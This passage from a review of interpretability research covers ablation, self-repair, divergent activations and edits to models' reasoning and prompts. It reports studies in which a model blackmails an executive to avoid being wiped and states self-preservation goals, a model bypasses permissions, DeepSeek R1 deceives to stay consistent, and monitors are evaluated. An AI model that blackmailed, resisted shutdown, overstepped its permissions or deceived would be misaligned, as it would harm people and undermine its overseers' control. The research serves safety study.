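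Models can also compensate for changes less drastic than removing a whole layer. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads, using ordinary text from the models' training data, and found self-repair. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Rushing and Nanda traced perhaps 30% of the repair to a step in which the model divides the running total by a measure of its size before calculating the scores. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct word scores 15, the head contributes 0.5 points of that, and removing it makes the remaining contributions 2% larger. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no later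 component has responded to the removal.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a single explanation covers the rest of the repair, which had looked too irregular to have one. In their view, the later components were already counteracting the removed component in the intact model, and the ablation only releases that opposition rather than switching them on.

To test this, they had four models judge whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that was otherwise identical. One or two neurons carried just over half of each model's preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons by degrees. On their scale, a dose λ of 1 is a neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the paired statement, and 0 is midway between. If they are right, a later unit's contribution E to the correct verdict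 should follow a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Suppose a unit has own = 0.2 and γ = −0.8. It contributes −0.6 in the intact model, opposing the correct verdict, and 0.2 when the signal is gone. Those two figures fit both a linear response to the signal and a unit that switches on to compensate for its loss. The two explanations differ at intermediate doses. At λ = 0.5, a linear response gives −0.2, whereas a unit that switched on only when the signal was nearly gone would still contribute about −0.6.

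Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the original signal. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch on this task, though it doesn't rule out other smooth curves.

The dose scale also shows that "removing" a neuron is ambiguous. If a neuron's value is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to zero is a dose of −2, which goes well past the value for the false statement. Setting it to an average of 3.5 is a dose of −0.25. Two researchers could report very different effects for the same neuron because they chose different replacement values.

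Other work supports the idea that much of the opposition exists before any damage. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in 5 of 7 model families, layers routinely reverse part of what the previous layer added. The reversal was stronger when the previous layer's output was stronger, so removing a layer also removes some of the correction that would have followed. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 lacks the pattern and still repairs itself. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from the largest GPT-2 model and measured a repair of 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from remaining components contributing more, rather than from components that suppress the answer doing so less. Repair also occurred when the researchers stored the heads' weights less precisely instead of removing the heads, so it isn't specific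 to ablation.

### Activations that no real text would produce

Overwriting part of a network can also create a combination of activations that the network would never produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common methods often do this, and that an intervention can then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

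In one example, a tiny network takes four numbers and adds the outputs of three units to get a score. It classifies the input as A if the score is above zero and as B otherwise. The third unit fires only if the first two numbers sum to more than the last two, which never happens with real inputs. To turn a B into an A, a researcher adds the average difference between the two classes, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One kind of B input, (0, 0, 1, 0), becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Its first two numbers now sum to 1 and its last two to 0.5, so the third unit fires.

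| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Real A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Real B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered B, first kind | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Altered B, second kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention changes the classification both times, but the first time it works only through a unit that plays no part in recognising real A inputs. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The first case resembles Johnston's gold chalice, which would shatter if dropped, but only because of the angel.

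Unnatural activations don't change the output if later layers ignore the unusual part. But a change that makes no difference in one context can alter the output in another, and nobody can test every context. Steering a model against evaluation awareness carries the same risk because it also pushes activations away from their usual values.

One remedy is to keep altered activations close to real ones. Grant and colleagues train an intervention with a penalty that grows as the altered activations move away from the average of real ones with the intended properties. On an artificial task, the penalty cut the distance between altered and real activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the intervention still worked more than 99% of the time. They caution that a smaller distance reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not remove it.

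Distance from real activations is a poor way to detect interventions that succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off, so they knew which interventions succeeded only because of a planted pathway. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance at identifying them, with AUCs from 0.21 to 0.46. These interventions tended to be closer to real activations than the others.

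In their own test, Liu and Chen repeat the altered run while holding each neuron later in the network within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision is lost. This detected the wrong-mechanism successes with an AUC of at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version did better on some models, but no version was reliable.

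In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, no more than 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. Ordinary patching experiments on these models may therefore be safer than the theory implies, unless abnormal combinations of activity are common. The figure was about 30% in one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, where an algorithm had searched for an intervention that would change the answer without using the directions that normally carry the information. There was already reason to doubt any success found that way.

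Searching for effective interventions is risky even without that restriction. Liu and Chen had an algorithm search for them in models with planted pathways. In the versions where individual neurons left their usual range, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. The algorithm looks for whatever changes the answer, and a hidden pathway can do that just as well as the real mechanism. On GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of successes that relied mainly on the pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

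### Inserted and resampled sentences

Researchers can also edit the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that a company will wipe it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models then blackmail him. In runs that led to blackmail, the researchers inserted a sentence that might discourage it, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical concern, and let the model continue.

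Some of the inserted sentences were handwritten, and others came from a different model or from the same model's reasoning in another run. These mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Macar and colleagues also tried resampling, in which the model itself writes many possible next sentences at that point and the researchers keep one with the intended meaning. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The results were similar in a scenario about whistleblowing.

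A handwritten sentence is usually one the model would not have written at that point, so what follows may be a reaction to an interruption, and weak evidence of how the model continues when it comes to the same idea by itself. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if the sentence were not there after 24.5% of handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. But it changed its immediate plan about equally often, after 65% of handwritten sentences and 67% of resampled ones. Much of the difference in final outcomes must therefore arise later, perhaps because the model returns to its old plan more easily after a sentence that didn't fit.

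A model can disregard text inserted into its reasoning without recognising that the text isn't its own. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that models detect edits to their own reasoning with very modest accuracy, and detect edits to another model's reasoning about as well.

Resampled sentences may also work better than handwritten ones because they are more specific, in which case some of the gap comes from what the sentences mean rather than from who wrote them. For example, one resampled sentence in Macar and colleagues' paper, "However, that's speculative", is aimed at the plan just before it, whereas a handwritten one, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could appear almost anywhere.

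Handwritten sentences are sometimes effective. On maths problems, the model ignored only 9.2% of them, compared with 32.3% of resampled ones, perhaps because a correction to a calculation depends less on context. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model reason about its next move in a grid, then interrupted it with a sentence asserting that its second choice was correct. When they made the model choose immediately, it switched to that move in 62.5 to 100% of cases, depending on how strongly it had preferred its first choice. A neutral control sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. The contrast with the blackmail experiments is probably due in large part to the inserted assertion naming an answer and the model having no time to reconsider.

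A monitor that inserts warnings into an agent's reasoning adds text the agent didn't write, so testing with handwritten sentences predicts that monitor's effect better than resampling does. Resampling is better for finding out what effect an idea has when nobody interferes.

Removing a sentence raises the problem of self-repair again, because the model can write the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly and analyzed only continuations in which the idea never reappeared. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four attempts, and the models acted almost the same without them. The divergence between outcomes with and without these statements was roughly 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points for two equally likely outcomes. Removing sentences that set out a plan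 had a larger effect.

The method is biased toward that second result, because a continuation that never again mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the deleted sentence contributed. The finding on self-preservation is more convincing, because selecting continuations this way would tend to exaggerate an effect, not hide one. Macar and colleagues still treat it as only suggestive, since a goal could influence a model without appearing in its text.

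### Explaining behaviour by editing the prompt

These experiments begin with a scenario that the researchers chose. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead presents CHIVE, an automated system developed at Anthropic that looks for causes of behaviour that nobody planned. It runs a model 30 times on each of many prompts, and a second model flags anything unexpected in the responses. An agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, again with 30 responses each, to see which change how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, a model kept making the same coding error because a function's parameters had misleading names.

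As in the tests with planted hints, 30 responses per version are enough to reliably detect only large changes, so CHIVE is better at finding one dominant cause than several small ones.

Karvonen and colleagues used the results to test tools that read activations. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript, a behaviour and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs the model could also use one of three tools of the kind that Anthropic relies on in its system cards. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually described the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never indicated whether the feature had caused the behaviour.

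A system card's finding that a model "viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions otherwise, and the tools give little evidence on that. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the behaviours in system cards are more sophisticated than the simple ones the tools failed on, and may be easier to read from activations. They also admit that those failures are not encouraging for harder behaviours. Until the tools improve, the researchers would treat causal claims based on them as suggestive.

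Aditya and Gerson also used edits in their case studies of model forensics, their term for investigating why a model did something suspicious. In one, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors and discovered that the company's main client was using the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content from the documents lowered the rate to 35%, a drop about three times as large as any other single edit produced. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several factors together.

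Some factors had a visible effect only after others were removed. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it noticeably lowered the rate after the researchers removed several stronger reasons. The logic is the same as in self-repair. If either of two reasons is enough for the model to act, removing one changes nothing, so an investigator who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

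An edit can also change more than the investigator intended. Kimi disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when the email was for the company's board and in 11% when it was for landlords. Aditya and Gerson attribute this to the reader's financial stake, and the low rates for a reporter (29%) and a regulator (23%) support that explanation. But a board, unlike landlords or reporters, is also entitled to see internal documents, so replacing the board with either of them changed the reader's entitlement as well as the financial stake.

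In another case, the researchers concluded that DeepSeek R1 had deceived to stay consistent with its earlier behaviour. They had constructed that earlier behaviour, so the deception was partly a product of the set-up. None of the other models they studied did this.

### Good estimates and bad choices

An accurate estimate of what an intervention does may not help researchers choose between interventions. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) compared ways of predicting what happens when combinations of components are removed from GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. Methods that allowed for interactions between pairs of components predicted the effects more accurately, but didn't reliably lead to better choices on GPT-2. Methods trained directly to predict the cost of each choice led to better choices, reducing that cost by 18.5% on GPT-2 and 8.9% on Qwen.

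One reason is that an average hides variation. Suppose we want to raise a score by 1 on every prompt, and we judge each edit by its mean squared error. The first edit raises the score by 2 on half of the prompts and leaves it unchanged on the rest, so its average effect is exactly right but its error is 1. The second raises the score by 0.8 on every prompt, so its error is 0.04. Someone who compared only the average effects would choose the first edit, even though its error is larger.

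Monitors can fail in a similar way. In one of Erramilli's tests, a monitor separated violations from permitted actions perfectly (AUC 1.000) but used its limited interventions badly because it did not account for how much harm each violation would do. If such a monitor can stop only one action, it may stop a trivial violation and let a disastrous one through.

### Why researchers still intervene

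Interventions can mislead in many ways, but observation alone can't separate what causes an output from what merely accompanies it. When Macar and colleagues had a model screen job applicants, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanied a rejection 99% of the time. Ranking sentences by their correlation with the decision would have put this one near the top, but resampling showed that it had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already settled the decision.

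Labels can also be misleading about what a unit does. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsity. They discovered only by intervening that many of these units did nothing in the intact model or worked against its verdict.

Okcu and colleagues found a similar gap in the model that moved around a grid. They could predict fairly well from its activations how settled its choice of move was (a correlation of 0.77). But when they steered those activations towards a particular move, the model switched to it in only 3.6% of cases, the same as with a random vector of equal size. They don't conclude that the model never uses this information, since a different edit might have worked. When they replaced the whole internal state for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with the state from another decision, the move changed to match that decision in up to 20.8%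 of cases. So something in that state influences the choice, but it may not be the part that researchers can read most easily.
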